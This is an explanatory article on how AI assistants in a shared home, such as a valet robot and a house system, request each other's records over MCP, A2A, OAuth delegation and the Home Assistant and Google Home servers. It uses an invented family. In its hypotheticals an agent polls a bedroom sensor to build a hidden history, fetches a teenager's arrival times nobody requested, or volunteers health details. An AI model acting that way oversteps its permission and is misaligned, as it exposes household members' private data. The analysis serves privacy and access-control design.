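# Data access between AI assistants in a shared home: who may read whose records

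## What does it mean for one household assistant to query another's records?

A household assistant, which engineers also call an agent, is an AI system that takes requests from the people in a home and acts for them through software tools or a physical body. A home can have several, such as a house system that runs the locks, lights and heating, a robot that moves about the rooms, and an assistant on each resident's phone. Each keeps records, which are anything it has stored and could return on request, such as a door log, a camera clip, a floor map or a remembered conversation. One assistant queries another when it asks for some of those records, usually to finish a job for somebody. The request may travel over a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an AI application read data and call tools that another system offers, or Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one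 agent hand another a task. Either way, the receiving system has to decide whether to answer, and the record is often about someone who neither made the request nor owns the device.

The parts of such a home already exist. *NEO Home Robot*, from the robot maker 1X, advertises a machine that uses what it sees and hears and recalls context from earlier conversations. Koetsier (2026) reported in November, in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, that some 1X employees keep a NEO head with no body on a shelf at home and use it to run their other devices. In one video the head picks a film and starts it on the television. The robot and the house system may therefore end up as one product, but for now a buyer can easily own one of each, from companies with no particular reason to trust each other.

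### An invented household and three queries

Take an invented household. Ana and Ben live with their daughter Mia, who is 15. Joan, a carer, visits once a week. They have a valet robot from one maker, which fetches, tidies and remembers what people tell it, and a house system from another maker, which runs the door lock, the motion sensors, the cameras and the heating. Three queries pass between the two machines:

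- Q1: the robot asks the house whether anyone is in the bedroom now.
- Q2: at Ben's request, the robot asks the house when Mia came home each day last week.
- Q3: the house asks the robot what Ben told it last night.

Each of these queries seems harmless. The robot has laundry to put away and should not walk in on anyone. Ben wonders whether Mia is getting back late. The house could turn the heating down if Ben has told the robot he will be away at the weekend.

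### What the machines have on file

Home Assistant's *Recorder*, a page in the documentation of an open-source house system, gives a good idea of how much builds up. Whenever a light, a thermometer or a door changes state, the software writes the change to a database, and it leaves nothing out unless someone sets a filter. A companion page, Home Assistant's *History*, gives ten days as the default life of the detailed history. That matters for Q2. If Ben asks on a Monday, all of last week is still there; if he waits until Saturday, the first days of it have gone. (Hourly statistics from measuring sensors, such as thermometers, stay indefinitely.)

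The smart lock maker Nuki describes its activity log as a full list of who locked or unlocked the door and when, and suggests using it to check that children got home safely from school. Nuki turns the log on by default, but reading it requires the lock's administration PIN.

The robot's files contain different kinds of data: camera images, sound, a map of the rooms, and conversations. Voice assistants are the closest comparison with a long track record. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2020) lists their data as audio clips, transcripts, and account data such as location, phone number, payment details and shopping lists. Third-party add-ons could get more just by asking, including a user's birthdate or blood type. The inventory in *Privacy across the boundary* (2026) includes home layout, schedules and, from a smart mattress, daily routine.

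It helps to sort all this by what a query could expose.

| Kind of exposure | From the house system | From the valet robot |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Whether someone is in the bedroom | Where the robot is, and its live camera picture |
| History | When the front door opened last week | Which rooms the robot entered, with saved images |
| Remembered conversation | Voice commands to a wall speaker | What Ben said last night |
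| Conclusions | Mia gets home later on Thursdays | Ben is sleeping badly |

Q1 asks for current state, Q2 for history and Q3 for a remembered conversation. Home Assistant separates state from history in its software. Without its recorder, it would still show what the home is doing now but would keep no history for its panels and graphs. But a robot could easily get around this separation by sending Q1 every minute and saving the answers. By evening it would have a history of the bedroom, regardless of what the house system deletes.

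The answer to any of the three queries can support a conclusion that the query did not request. For *OurData*, Lee, Ghaiumy Anaraky and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people from ten Korean families about sensors at home. One mother said that combined logs show the whole family's daily rhythm. Participants were mostly unconcerned about raw heart-rate figures, but they treated the same measurements as sensitive once a service had turned them into health information. An assistant can also leak a sensitive fact (disclose it to someone not entitled to it) without stating it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes an agent that omits the fact but gives the recipient enough context to work it out. For example, the house might withhold Mia's arrival time on Thursday but report that the hall light came on at one in the morning, while Ana and Ben were in bed. A filter that looks for arrival times would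 not flag that message.

### Who is asking, and about whom

Most of the vocabulary for these queries comes from the shared computers of the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit the system can hold accountable. Authenticating means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, while authorizing means granting a principal access to certain information.

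In Q2 the house can authenticate the robot, say with a secret key that the two exchanged at set-up. This establishes that the message came from the robot, but not that Ben is behind it. If Joan asked the robot the same question, the house might receive an identical message. Ben and the robot are both principals here, and the house can only authorize the combination (this robot, acting for Ben) if the request carries both identities in a form the house can check.

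Mia appears nowhere in that exchange, though she is the data subject, the person the record is about. The 1975 glossary has no entry for such a person. In Q1 the data subject is whoever is in the bedroom, which might be Joan. A record can also have more than one data subject. In Q3 Ben is both the source of the words and their subject, but if he complained last night about Mia's grades, Mia is a subject too. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) makes this point about anyone whom a user mentions to a chatbot. According to *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), domestic workers in the UK went from passive data subjects at work to administrators of the devices in their own homes, so Joan may well understand door logs perfectly and still have no say over the one that records her. Even her agreement would need renewing, because *Navigating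 human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) notes that consent in home care is rarely a one-time event, since staff rotate, relatives visit and people's cognition changes.

### Reading, passing on and acting

Even if the house authorizes the robot to read Mia's arrival times, that permission may not let the robot share them. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) hold that an agent's work needs a separate authorization at every boundary between parties, and that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it.

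Q2 has several such boundaries. The house releases the times to the robot, which is a read. The robot then tells Ben, which is a disclosure to a person. If the robot uses its maker's servers to turn the timestamps into a spoken sentence, that is another disclosure, to a company nobody in the family had in mind. The smart speakers that Edu and colleagues reviewed similarly sent everything after the wake word to the provider's cloud. If the robot hands the job to the assistant on Ben's phone, it brings in another principal. If it then sets an alarm for any evening when Mia is not back by nine, it is acting on the record, which Ben did not ask for and the house may never have meant to allow.

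The same split applies to Q1. The robot needs to find out that the bedroom is occupied so that it can stay out, but that doesn't mean it may tell a caller at the front door that Ana is in bed. Saltzer and Schroeder call this restriction confinement, which lets a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. Confinement is hard to achieve in a machine that can release data through a loudspeaker or an internet connection.

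### Lists, roles and capabilities

An access-control list is stored with a record and names the principals who may access it. The house might keep one list for the bedroom sensor (Ana, Ben, the robot) and another for the front-door log (Ana, Ben). When Q2 arrives, the house looks for the robot on the door-log list, does not find it, and refuses. Anyone in charge of the list can easily see who has access and can revoke it by removing a name. But if Ana adds the robot so that Ben's question will work, a plain list lets the robot read the log on anyone's behalf.

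Permissions can be granted to roles instead of directly to people. The household gives "parent" access to the door log and "carer" the front-door code, and keeps a separate list showing that Ana and Ben are parents and Joan is the carer. If another carer replaces Joan, only the list has to change. The nearest term in Saltzer and Schroeder is "protection group", a principal that several individuals may use. Roles are coarse, since being a "parent" lets Ben read the door log for any day and any purpose.

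A capability is like an unforgeable ticket that names an object and gives access to whoever presents it. Ben could have the house issue the robot a ticket for the front-door log, and the house would then check only the ticket, not who held it. Ben might later want to revoke that access, but in *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of the same 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder explain that in the simple version of the scheme the grantor cannot disable a copy that someone has stored. The holder can also give out further copies without the grantor's knowledge, and finding out who has access means tracking down every copy. Their remedies include a mark that forbids copying and a counter that limits how long the chain of holders can grow.

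*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) describes research on access control for home robots as quite limited. It suggests that the strict controls used in factories and laboratories would probably be impractical for a robot that several relatives use all day.

### Five parameters of a proper flow

Lists, roles and capabilities all settle who can reach which record. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, object that access-control models of this family leave out the setting in which information moves, and the expectations that belong to it. The theory they use instead, contextual integrity, comes from the work of Helen Nissenbaum. It treats a flow of information as proper when the flow fits the norms of its context, and it describes every flow by five parameters. For Q2 they are:

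- Sender: the house system, from its door log.
- Recipient: Ben, by way of the robot, which is a recipient too.
- Data subject: Mia.
- Information type: the times she came home, day by day, for a week.
- Transmission principle, the condition under which the information moves: here, that a parent asked. It could instead be that Mia agreed, or that there is an emergency.

Changing any one of these creates a different flow, which needs its own justification. If Joan received the times instead of Ben, most people would want a reason. Adding a photograph to each entry would also change the flow, even if Ben remained the recipient. Ur, Jung and Schechter (2014), in *Intruders Versus Intrusiveness*, asked 13 teenagers and 11 parents about a very similar case. All the parents wanted entry logs with photographs, and most of the teenagers preferred text alone or no log. The sample is small, but the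 two groups that disagreed match the recipient and the data subject in Q2, so the family may not have a shared norm.

Larger surveys come close to Q2 but don't answer it. Apthorpe and colleagues had 1,731 American adults judge 3,840 flows built from combinations of parameters. The senders included a door lock, the recipients included immediate family and other devices in the home, and one information type was the times the subject is home. But the subject was always the device's owner. The researchers left children, spouses, roommates and guests for follow-up work, so their results can't be assumed to apply to Mia. *Who Cares?* provides some evidence on visitors like Joan. The recipient and the purpose of sharing affected acceptance most, and logs of interactions were more acceptable than audio or video. He, Reitinger and colleagues (2024) found in *Contextualizing Interpersonal Data Sharing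 in Smart Homes* that comfort with a given control, such as explicit approval or time-limited access, also varied with the recipient and the data. A single switch that reads "let the robot see the house's records" therefore seems a poor fit for these preferences.

### Why agents are harder to fence than fixed software

If a household had a list of its data flows, it could in principle write down the five parameters for each one it approves of. It can get such a list for conventional software. A heating scheduler reads the temperature and occupancy sensors because a programmer wrote those calls into it, and it will read the same sensors next year.

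When an agent of the kind that *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes is given a goal, its model decides whether to look something up, what to ask for and what to do with the answer. Suppose Ben tells the robot to have a hot dinner ready when Mia gets in. The robot could ask Mia's phone assistant when she expects to be back. It could request last week's door log and work out her average arrival time, which is Q2 again, except that Ben never asked for it. Or it could wait for the door to open and then start the oven. Dinner arrives in each case, a little later in the last, but the robot gets very different amounts of information about Mia.

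Zhou and Zhang write the choice as a formula. Let Π(*g*) be the plans that reach the goal *g* to an acceptable standard, *A*(π) the permissions that a plan π requires, and *G* the permissions now in force. The agent should look for a plan π in Π(*g*) with *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, meaning one that needs no new permissions. If several qualify, it should weigh how much each one reads and discloses, along with cost and the user's effort. The order of these steps matters because a checker that sees only the door-log plan, and trims its permissions to the minimum, will find that the plan does need a week of Mia's arrivals and approve them, even though waiting by the oven would have required none of that data.

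Nobody can specify *G* perfectly in advance, because the robot may not discover that the door log exists until it is halfway through the job. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing in stages. The robot first gets limited permission to explore, then makes a specific request for more if no plan fits. For Ben's robot, exploring might mean learning that the house keeps a door log without reading any of it. If the robot still needs the log, it has to ask someone, but the formula doesn't determine whether that should be Ben, Ana or Mia.

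## How does a request pass from one assistant to another?

Suppose Ben tells the robot to put the laundry away, and the robot sends Q1 before it opens the bedroom door. Over MCP, the robot treats the house as a set of tools and calls the one that reports whether a room is occupied. Over A2A, it treats the house as another agent and gives it the task of finding out whether the bedroom is free. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that in practice one server handles both protocols.

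The Agentic AI Foundation now looks after both standards. Its August announcement, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), lists mostly business uses for A2A, such as supply chains and finance. The closest to household use is on phones, where Huawei's assistant Celia uses A2A to hand work to agents inside apps. The tool names and permissions below are therefore invented, as is the family.

### The robot calls a tool over MCP

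Somebody first has to tell the robot where the house's MCP server is, which Ben could do by scanning a code at set-up. The robot can then send the server a discovery request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires every server to answer with its identity, its capabilities and the protocol versions it supports. Because the server is describing itself, the robot has to rely on the certificate behind the encrypted connection to verify that it has reached the right machine.

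The robot proves its own standing with a token, a digital credential that carries a permission and its limits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how to get one:

1. The robot sends a request without a token. The house refuses, names the permission it wants to see (say `occupancy:read`) and points to a description of where to get it.
2. The robot follows the pointer to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens for this house. It identifies itself there, preferably with a web address at which its maker publishes the robot's details.
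3. The authorization server shows Ben a page on his phone, and he approves.
4. The robot receives a token made out for this one MCP server.
5. The robot repeats its request with the token attached, and attaches it to every request after that.

Next the robot asks which tools are available. The house may tailor the list to the token, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), so a robot with permission to check occupancy need never learn that there is a tool for the door log. The robot's language model picks a tool, and the robot sends a message whose core looks like this:

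```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_room_occupancy",
    "arguments": { "room": "bedroom" }
  }
}
```

A function in the house's software checks the token, reads the motion sensor and returns `{"occupied": true}`. The house can publish a schema, a formal description of what the tool's results may contain, and the results must then conform to it.

Two of the rules for tools matter more in a home than they might in an office. The first is that servers must limit how often a client can call them. This is relevant to the robot that builds its own history of the bedroom by asking every minute, but the rule gives no figure, and one call a minute is not many. The specification also recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call. Ben won't approve every laundry trip, so he will probably decide once, at set-up, and forget about it.

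If the robot later tries Q2 with the same token, the house should refuse and name the missing permission, such as `doorlog:read`. The robot can then ask the authorization server for a broader token. This is close to the staged authorization that Zhou and Zhang suggest. Under Model Context Protocol, the robot requests the new permission together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose the old ones. The drawback is that its permissions tend to grow with each new kind of errand, and no step in the routine reduces them.

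### The robot gives the house a task over A2A

If the house runs an agent, the robot looks for its Agent Card, a small file that describes the agent and lists its skills, address and login methods. A2A defines a standard web path for the card and also allows catalogues of agents or manual configuration. A house system reachable only on the home network may have no public web address, so Ben would probably have to supply the card's location at set-up here too.

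The robot should check the house's certificate, and it can also check a digital signature on the card if the house's maker has chosen to add one. Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, warns that someone could copy a card and change only the address, which would send the robot's questions to a stranger. A valid signature rules out that kind of tampering. Someone in the household still has to decide whether the organization that signed the card should receive the questions.

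In the other direction, the house must authenticate every request. The robot gets its credential beforehand by whatever method the card lists. The credential is often the same kind of token that MCP uses.

The message carries an identifier and one or more parts, which may be text, files or structured data. For Q1, a single line of text is enough: "Is anyone in the bedroom? I have laundry to put away." The house's agent interprets the robot's request, consults whatever sensors and records it chooses, and returns a finished task with the answer attached. For a request this small, it can also reply with a message instead of a task. For longer jobs, the task stays open, and the robot can check on it, follow a stream of updates or ask for a notification.

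A2A treats each agent as opaque to the others. The robot sees the house assistant's agent card, the task's progress and the result, but not the assistant's tools, memory or plan. If the house assistant read last night's camera footage to answer a question about the bedroom, nothing in the exchange would show it.

### Who writes the answer

The important difference between the two routes is how the reply is produced. When the robot calls `get_room_occupancy`, it can only get back true or false, because a programmer decided that in advance. The house's maker can test the function, and Ana could read its description and know what she is agreeing to. At worst, the function reveals that someone is in a bedroom.

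An agent may use a language model to write its reply. Asked the same question, it might answer "Yes" or "Yes, Ana went to lie down at two with a headache". Both answers are correct and helpful, but the second includes a health detail that nobody requested. Asking for structured data instead of a sentence doesn't fully solve this, since the model may still choose what goes into the fields.

Asking the agent does have an advantage over calling the tool, though. The robot told the house's agent why it was asking, so a well-behaved agent could reply "Leave the laundry outside the door", which serves the purpose and discloses less than an answer of true or false would, although the robot may guess the reason. A tool could do the same only if a programmer had thought to write one such as `may_enter_room`. A later section discusses how often real models choose the discreet answer.

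The distinction between the two standards is also less clear than their names suggest. A maker could put a language model behind an MCP tool, or have an A2A agent answer occupancy questions with ten lines of ordinary code, and the robot can't always detect which is producing the reply. A household that wants predictable answers should therefore ask the maker, because the protocol's name doesn't provide this information.

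### A token that names Ben and the robot

MCP's tokens come from OAuth, the standard behind the screen where a user lets an app see a calendar. The user logs in to the service that holds the data and approves the request, and the app receives a token instead of the user's password. The token can give access to only part of the account, and it can expire.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out a way for one token to name both Ben and the robot. Their standard, also known as RFC 8693, describes how a program can trade tokens it already has for a new one. The robot sends the authorization server a token that represents Ben, called the subject token, and one that represents itself, called the actor token. If the server's rules allow the combination, the robot gets back something like this:

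```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.house.example",
  "aud": "https://house.example/mcp",
  "sub": "ben",
  "act": { "sub": "valet-robot" },
  "scope": "occupancy:read",
  "exp": 1796483400
}
```

The first two fields name the issuer and the one server that should accept the token. `sub` is the person represented, `act` is the agent acting for that person, and `scope` is what the agent may do. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 15:10 UTC on 5 December 2026. The issuer signs the whole token, so the robot can't change `occupancy:read` to `doorlog:read` without detection.

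Because the house has both names, it can apply rules that depend on the pair. It might let Ben read the door log in the house's own app but refuse the robot when it requests the same log for him. Ordinary OAuth tokens already often record which application obtained them, but `act` adds an explicit statement that one party is acting for another.

`sub` stands for "subject", which is confusing here because it doesn't mean the data subject. In a token for Q2, `sub` would be Ben, not Mia.

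Even with this token, the house can mistake Joan's request for Ben's. The token shows only that the robot presented one of Ben's tokens and that the authorization server accepted it, so the house still relies on the robot to match each voice or face to the right token.

If Ben asks the assistant on his phone a question and that assistant asks the robot, the token can record this longer chain by nesting one `act` inside another. The outer `act` names the robot, which is now asking, and the inner one names the phone assistant. The standard treats earlier actors as information only, so the house is supposed to base its decision on Ben and the robot. The standard also doesn't define how to preserve and check the chain over several exchanges.

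Attempts to solve this have had mixed results so far. McGuinness (2026) argues in an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards give no consistent way to represent delegation across different types of token. Another draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have let a request for the user's consent identify the specific agent seeking access, but it has expired. Model Context Protocol doesn't list token exchange among the standards its authorization rules are based on, so a home system can follow those rules exactly without its tokens ever containing an `act` field.

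### What happens if the robot uses Ben's login

Ben can get all this working quickly by typing his house password into the robot. Q1 and Q2 then succeed, but the robot can also do anything else Ben can do, which probably includes unlocking the front door. When the robot checks the bedroom at three o'clock, the house's log records that Ben did it, and Ana can't see that it was the robot. Ben also can't cut off the robot's access without changing his own password.

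RFC 8693 has a milder version of this, called impersonation. The robot goes through a token exchange, but the new token leaves out `act`. According to Token Protocol Explorer, an online explainer, the result looks the same as a token Ben obtained himself. The token can still be narrow and short-lived, which makes it much better than a password, but the house again can't distinguish the robot from Ben.

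South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give a medical example of the harm in which nobody is malicious. A doctor's AI agent logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials that don't describe its limits. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and sends it everything, including a video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the login had shown what kind of system the agent was, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

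Ben could instruct the robot never to look at Mia's records, but South and colleagues call current limits of this kind one-sided because the service receiving the request has no information about them. If the robot misreads or loses the instruction, its login is still valid, so the house returns the records.

### Two proposals for stricter delegation

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed "authenticated delegation", which would let a service verify three facts about an agent: that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that the person has granted the permissions it needs. The agent's credential contains its identity and properties, the delegated permissions and the contexts in which they apply, information about the user, and signatures that let others check the credential. The scheme extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in, so a house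 system wouldn't need entirely new machinery.

Parts of the proposal fit a home well. It calls for agents to authenticate each other, so the robot would also check that the house is the one Ana and Ben live in. A person could issue separate credentials for separate contexts, and a service could reject requests that cross between them. Ben's robot might hold one credential for housework and another for family matters, and the house would refuse a request for the door log made with the housework credential. South and colleagues also want to translate permissions written in everyday language into access rules that someone can inspect.

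The paper criticized MCP for offering communication and optional access controls without broader identity management. MCP now has the OAuth scheme described above, so part of that criticism is out of date. The harder problem for a household remains, because the user is the one who delegates. The credential can prove that Ben authorized the robot to fetch Mia's arrival times, but it doesn't show whether he had the right to do so.

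SAGA, a security architecture that Georgios Syros and colleagues at Northeastern University published in 2025, separates permission to make contact from permission to keep making requests. Users register their agents with a central provider, along with a policy on which other agents may contact them. When the robot first tries to contact the house, the provider checks the house's policy. If the policy allows contact, the robot receives what it needs to set up a shared secret with the house, including a one-time key. The house then issues the robot a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The robot attaches the token to each request and must apply again once it reaches either limit.

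This helps with the robot that polls the bedroom. If the house issues tokens for twenty requests, a robot that asks one question a minute uses up a token in twenty minutes, which gives the house a chance to detect the polling. But the single request in Q2 could reveal more about Mia than a hundred occupancy checks, so the house still needs rules about which records each request may reach. The design also requires a provider that both makers trust, and that company would learn which agents in the home talk to each other.

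### What the current specifications settle

The latest revision of MCP went live on 28 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). A2A's specification reached version 1.0 in March, with a minor update, 1.0.1, in May. Some software makers still use the March version; MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list 1.0.0 for a release of 2 November. MCP and A2A compare as follows on permission to read a household's records.

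| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Must the house check permission? | Servers must have access controls, but the OAuth scheme is optional | Yes, on every operation |
| Does the request name the operation? | Yes, by the tool's name | No, the house infers it from the message |
| Who defines what a permission covers? | The house's maker or whoever issues its tokens | The house's maker |
| What if a permission is missing? | An error that should list the missing permissions | The house can pause the task and explain what it needs |

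Under MCP, the house must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and it may not pass the robot's token to another service, such as the lock maker's cloud. But MCP doesn't define standard household permissions, so one maker's `occupancy:read` might cover current bedroom occupancy, while another's might include the past week. It also doesn't specify how the authorization server works, and neither did the Model Context Protocol (2025) revision. The maker therefore decides what Ben sees on the approval page, and whether Ana or Mia sees anything.

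The scheme also applies only to connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A program that runs on the same machine as the MCP server and connects to it directly instead gets its credentials from the environment it runs in. Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an MCP deployment typically involves more than a user and an application. In Ana and Ben's home, the robot's maker, the house's maker and the company that runs the login service could be three separate businesses.

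A2A requires more checking but defines less of what the house should check. The house must establish what a caller may see before it runs any search that could reveal whether a record exists. It can base its rules on user identity, roles, or anything else its maker chooses. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* describes a practical difficulty with that freedom. A rule such as "the robot may not call `get_door_log`" works over MCP because the request contains that name. Over A2A, the robot may write "Has Mia been getting back late?", and the house has to interpret the sentence before it can apply any such rule. AGNTCY is an open project that builds identity tools for agents, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but this one seems real.

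AGNTCY proposes that the caller also declare, in a fixed form, the operation it wants. The declaration could only narrow what the caller may do, because otherwise a robot could gain access just by declaring an operation. The house would still compare the declaration with the work the message calls for. Nobody has registered an extension for this yet.

A2A 1.0 also lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorization, which seems well suited to Q2. Ben asks the robot about last week, the robot passes the question to the house, and the house pauses the task because it needs approval first. The robot is working on a task for Ben, so it can pause that one too and pass the request up to him, and he taps "approve".

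The chain of paused tasks leads back towards whoever started it, which is a problem in Q2 because Ben started it and has the most interest in saying yes. A2A also permits the house to message a person directly, so its maker could have it ask Ana or Mia, but the maker would have to build that. The protocol doesn't define what Ben's approval covers, either. AGNTCY quotes a working draft that leaves the scope, validity and revocation of the permission to the implementer, the issuer or an extension. The same draft says that pausing to ask doesn't itself authorize anything, and that an approval shouldn't automatically carry over to later messages on the same task. So if Ben approves sending last week's times, the house can't assume that it may also send next week's.

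### What Matter controls underneath

Many newer locks, lights and sensors also follow Matter, a standard that lets devices and controllers from different makers work together. Each device keeps its own access-control list. An entry gives one or more controllers a level of privilege, from viewing to administering, over all or specific parts of the device. For example, the house system might be allowed to view the bedroom's occupancy sensor and operate the front-door lock.

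This is a third path for Q1. If the household adds the robot to the sensor's list, the robot can read the sensor directly, bypassing any rules the house applies to MCP or A2A requests. The entries name controllers and groups, so the sensor can distinguish the robot from the house system but cannot determine whether the robot is working for Ben or Joan.

Matter's lists cover only a small part of the stored history. They apply to a device's present state, the commands it accepts and the recent events it still holds, which on a lock can include who last opened it. Once the house system has copied those events into its database, the lock's list does not govern the copies. Q2 is a request for a week of arrivals from that database, so the answer depends on the house system's own settings.

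## What do today's smart-home platforms let an outside assistant read?

Home Assistant and Google Home both now offer MCP servers through which an outside assistant can read a home's records, which makes it possible to try Q1 and Q2 against real settings. Q1 is fairly easy to allow on either platform. Q2 is harder to allow safely, because Home Assistant's settings give an assistant either no stored history or all of it, and an agent connected to Google Home reportedly reaches the event history of every device. Q3 runs in the other direction and depends mostly on the robot's maker. (Amazon, Apple and Samsung have their own platforms and rules, so none of these results carries over to them.)

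### Home Assistant's two sets of tools

Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* documentation describes two sets of tools built into its server. The "Device control" set can read and control only the entities that the household has exposed to voice assistants. An entity is a single sensor, device or function, such as the bedroom's motion sensor. The "Home Assistant" set can read all entities, logs and history and perform any action, but only an administrator's account can use it. Integrations, the add-ons that connect Home Assistant to other products, can provide more sets.

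The two sets roughly separate current state from history. Device control lets an assistant read what the exposed devices are doing now, while the other set includes the history along with everything else. A household therefore can't use the sets to share the front door's history and keep the bedroom's private.

The server has a main address, and four options control what an assistant gets there.

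| Option | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expose all AI tools | On | Offers every set, including any that integrations add later |
| AI tools | Used only when the first option is off | Lets the household choose which sets to offer |
| Require an administrator account | On | Refuses every other kind of account |
| Read-only | Off | Removes the tools that can change something |

In households that set up the server before the first and third options existed, both options stay off so that the households' assistants keep working. Two families running the same software version may therefore have different settings without having chosen them.

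The administrator requirement stops Joan from connecting an assistant with an ordinary account. But combined with the first option, it means that only accounts that can read everything will work. If Ben follows the default steps, he signs in as an administrator, and the robot can look up the history of any sensor in the house as far back as the database goes.

The read-only option removes tools such as "Call action", which an assistant could use to operate the heating or the lock, and keeps the ones that only look things up. This stops an assistant from unlocking the door by mistake, but Mia's arrival times are as easy to read as before.

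### Addresses that ignore the options

Each set of tools also has its own address, where the four options don't apply. These addresses are never read-only, and all except the Device control address require an administrator.

Suppose Ana limits the main address to Device control and makes it read-only. Ben, who is also an administrator, can still connect the robot to the separate address for the "Home Assistant" set, which lets it read the whole history and act on any device. The kind of account the robot uses therefore matters more than the options do. With an ordinary account, the only individual address it can connect to is the one for Device control.

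Assistants may have their own safeguards. Home Assistant notes that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, asks the user before it uses a tool unless the user has chosen to always allow it. That's useful to Ben, but the family can't rely on every assistant to do this, since another company's robot may not ask. Claude also connects from the cloud, even when someone uses the desktop app, so the family would have to make its house system reachable from the internet. They would have to do the same for a robot whose language model runs on its maker's servers and connects to the house from there.

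### Q1 and Q2 in Home Assistant

To allow Q1 and as little else as possible, Ana could do the following:

1. Expose the bedroom's occupancy sensor to voice assistants.
2. Turn off "Expose all AI tools" and select only Device control.
3. Turn off the administrator requirement and give the robot an ordinary account.
4. Turn on read-only, and connect the robot to the main address.

The robot can now find out whether anyone is in the bedroom, but it will probably get other information too. Device control includes a tool called "Get live context", whose output matches a text snapshot of the current state of the exposed entities. The invented `get_room_occupancy` tool returned only true or false, but this tool's answer to Q1 may also include the state of the kitchen lights, the front door and any other exposed entities. Ana can at least fetch the same snapshot herself, which Home Assistant suggests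 as a way to check what data an AI app receives.

Another drawback of the list of exposed entities is that it exists for voice assistants. Once Ana adds the bedroom sensor for the robot, someone in the kitchen may be able to ask a wall speaker whether the bedroom is occupied. Removing the sensor from the list blocks both the speaker and the robot, unless the robot has an administrator's account and the larger set of tools, in which case it can read entities that nobody has exposed.

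The server doesn't support MCP notifications either, so a robot waiting for the bedroom to empty would have to query the server repeatedly. From outside, those queries would look the same as those of a robot building up a history of the room.

Q2 fails under these settings, which is probably what Ana would want. If she and Ben decide to allow it, they have to offer the "Home Assistant" set and give the robot an administrator's account, because no other built-in set can read history. No option limits the robot to one door or one week, so to answer a question about Mia, it gets access to the records of everyone in the house, including Joan's visits.

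That access also makes it easier to work out who came home. A simple door sensor records that the front door opened at 16:10, but not who opened it. A robot that can read every entity could check whether Mia's bedroom light came on two minutes later. If it could read only the door's history, it would have to guess, unless the lock records names, as Nuki's log does.

Even if Device control exposes only the front-door sensor's current state, a robot could build its own log by polling the sensor repeatedly. To refuse Q2 for good, the family would also need to keep the door off the exposed list.

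### Google's Home MCP

Google announced its own server, Home MCP, on 16 September 2026. *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home* (Li, 2026) reports that Claude, Hermes, OpenClaw, Google's Antigravity and any other agent that can call MCP tools can use it. A valet robot that can call MCP tools would presumably qualify.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* that a connected agent can access every device and its event history, from Nest doorbells and thermostats to Matter light bulbs. Google gave examples of what early testers had built. One agent summarised footage from several cameras, and a parent could ask what the children did when they got home and receive the clips. Others counted the loads of laundry in a week, announced through a speaker that a long task was finished, or built a custom dashboard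 to replace Google's app.

The example about the children adds video to Q2, in which Ben asked only for times. A clip shows even more than the photographs that parents and teenagers disagreed about in the study by Ur and colleagues.

Google blocks agents from unlocking doors, which limits the damage if an agent makes a mistake or is hijacked. But answering Q2 doesn't require control of the lock. Even if the block also hid the lock's records, a doorbell camera would show Mia arriving.

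Google's set-up guide warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. The warning is about what an agent might do to the home's devices. For the three queries, the more relevant risk is that an agent does exactly what its user asked and tells Ben things Mia would rather keep from him.

Few households can try this for now. Early access is limited to English-language use in the United States by subscribers to Google Home Premium Advanced, which costs $20 a month. Constantin writes that it opened on the day of the announcement, but Bonk (2026) reported in *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* that subscribers would get it "in the coming weeks". The user also has to create a project in Google Cloud, the company's service for developers, then switch on the Home API, configure an OAuth consent screen,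 obtain a client ID and secret, and publish the result as an app. Google suggests letting the agent do the configuration, but the prompt it supplied for this still pointed to a test server.

### Can Ben share some devices and withhold others?

Ben might want to give the robot access to the lights but not the cameras, or to the home's current state but not last month's. It isn't clear whether Home MCP's consent screen lets him do either. Constantin describes an agent that reaches every device, which suggests the screen doesn't, though this may only be what happens when a user approves everything.

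Google's rules for ordinary apps are a further hint of what an outside assistant might be able to read. Google's *Permissions API* describes how these apps ask for access through the Home APIs, an older route into the same homes. If a developer hasn't registered an app with Google's console for home developers, the app is "unverified". Up to 100 named test users can approve it, and it then gets access to all the supported devices in the home. A registered app can ask only for the device types Google has approved for it.

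A Home MCP user who creates a private project looks more like the first kind of developer than the second. If Google applies the same rule to Home MCP, the robot gets access to everything. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the two routes may well work differently and Home MCP users have to publish their app.

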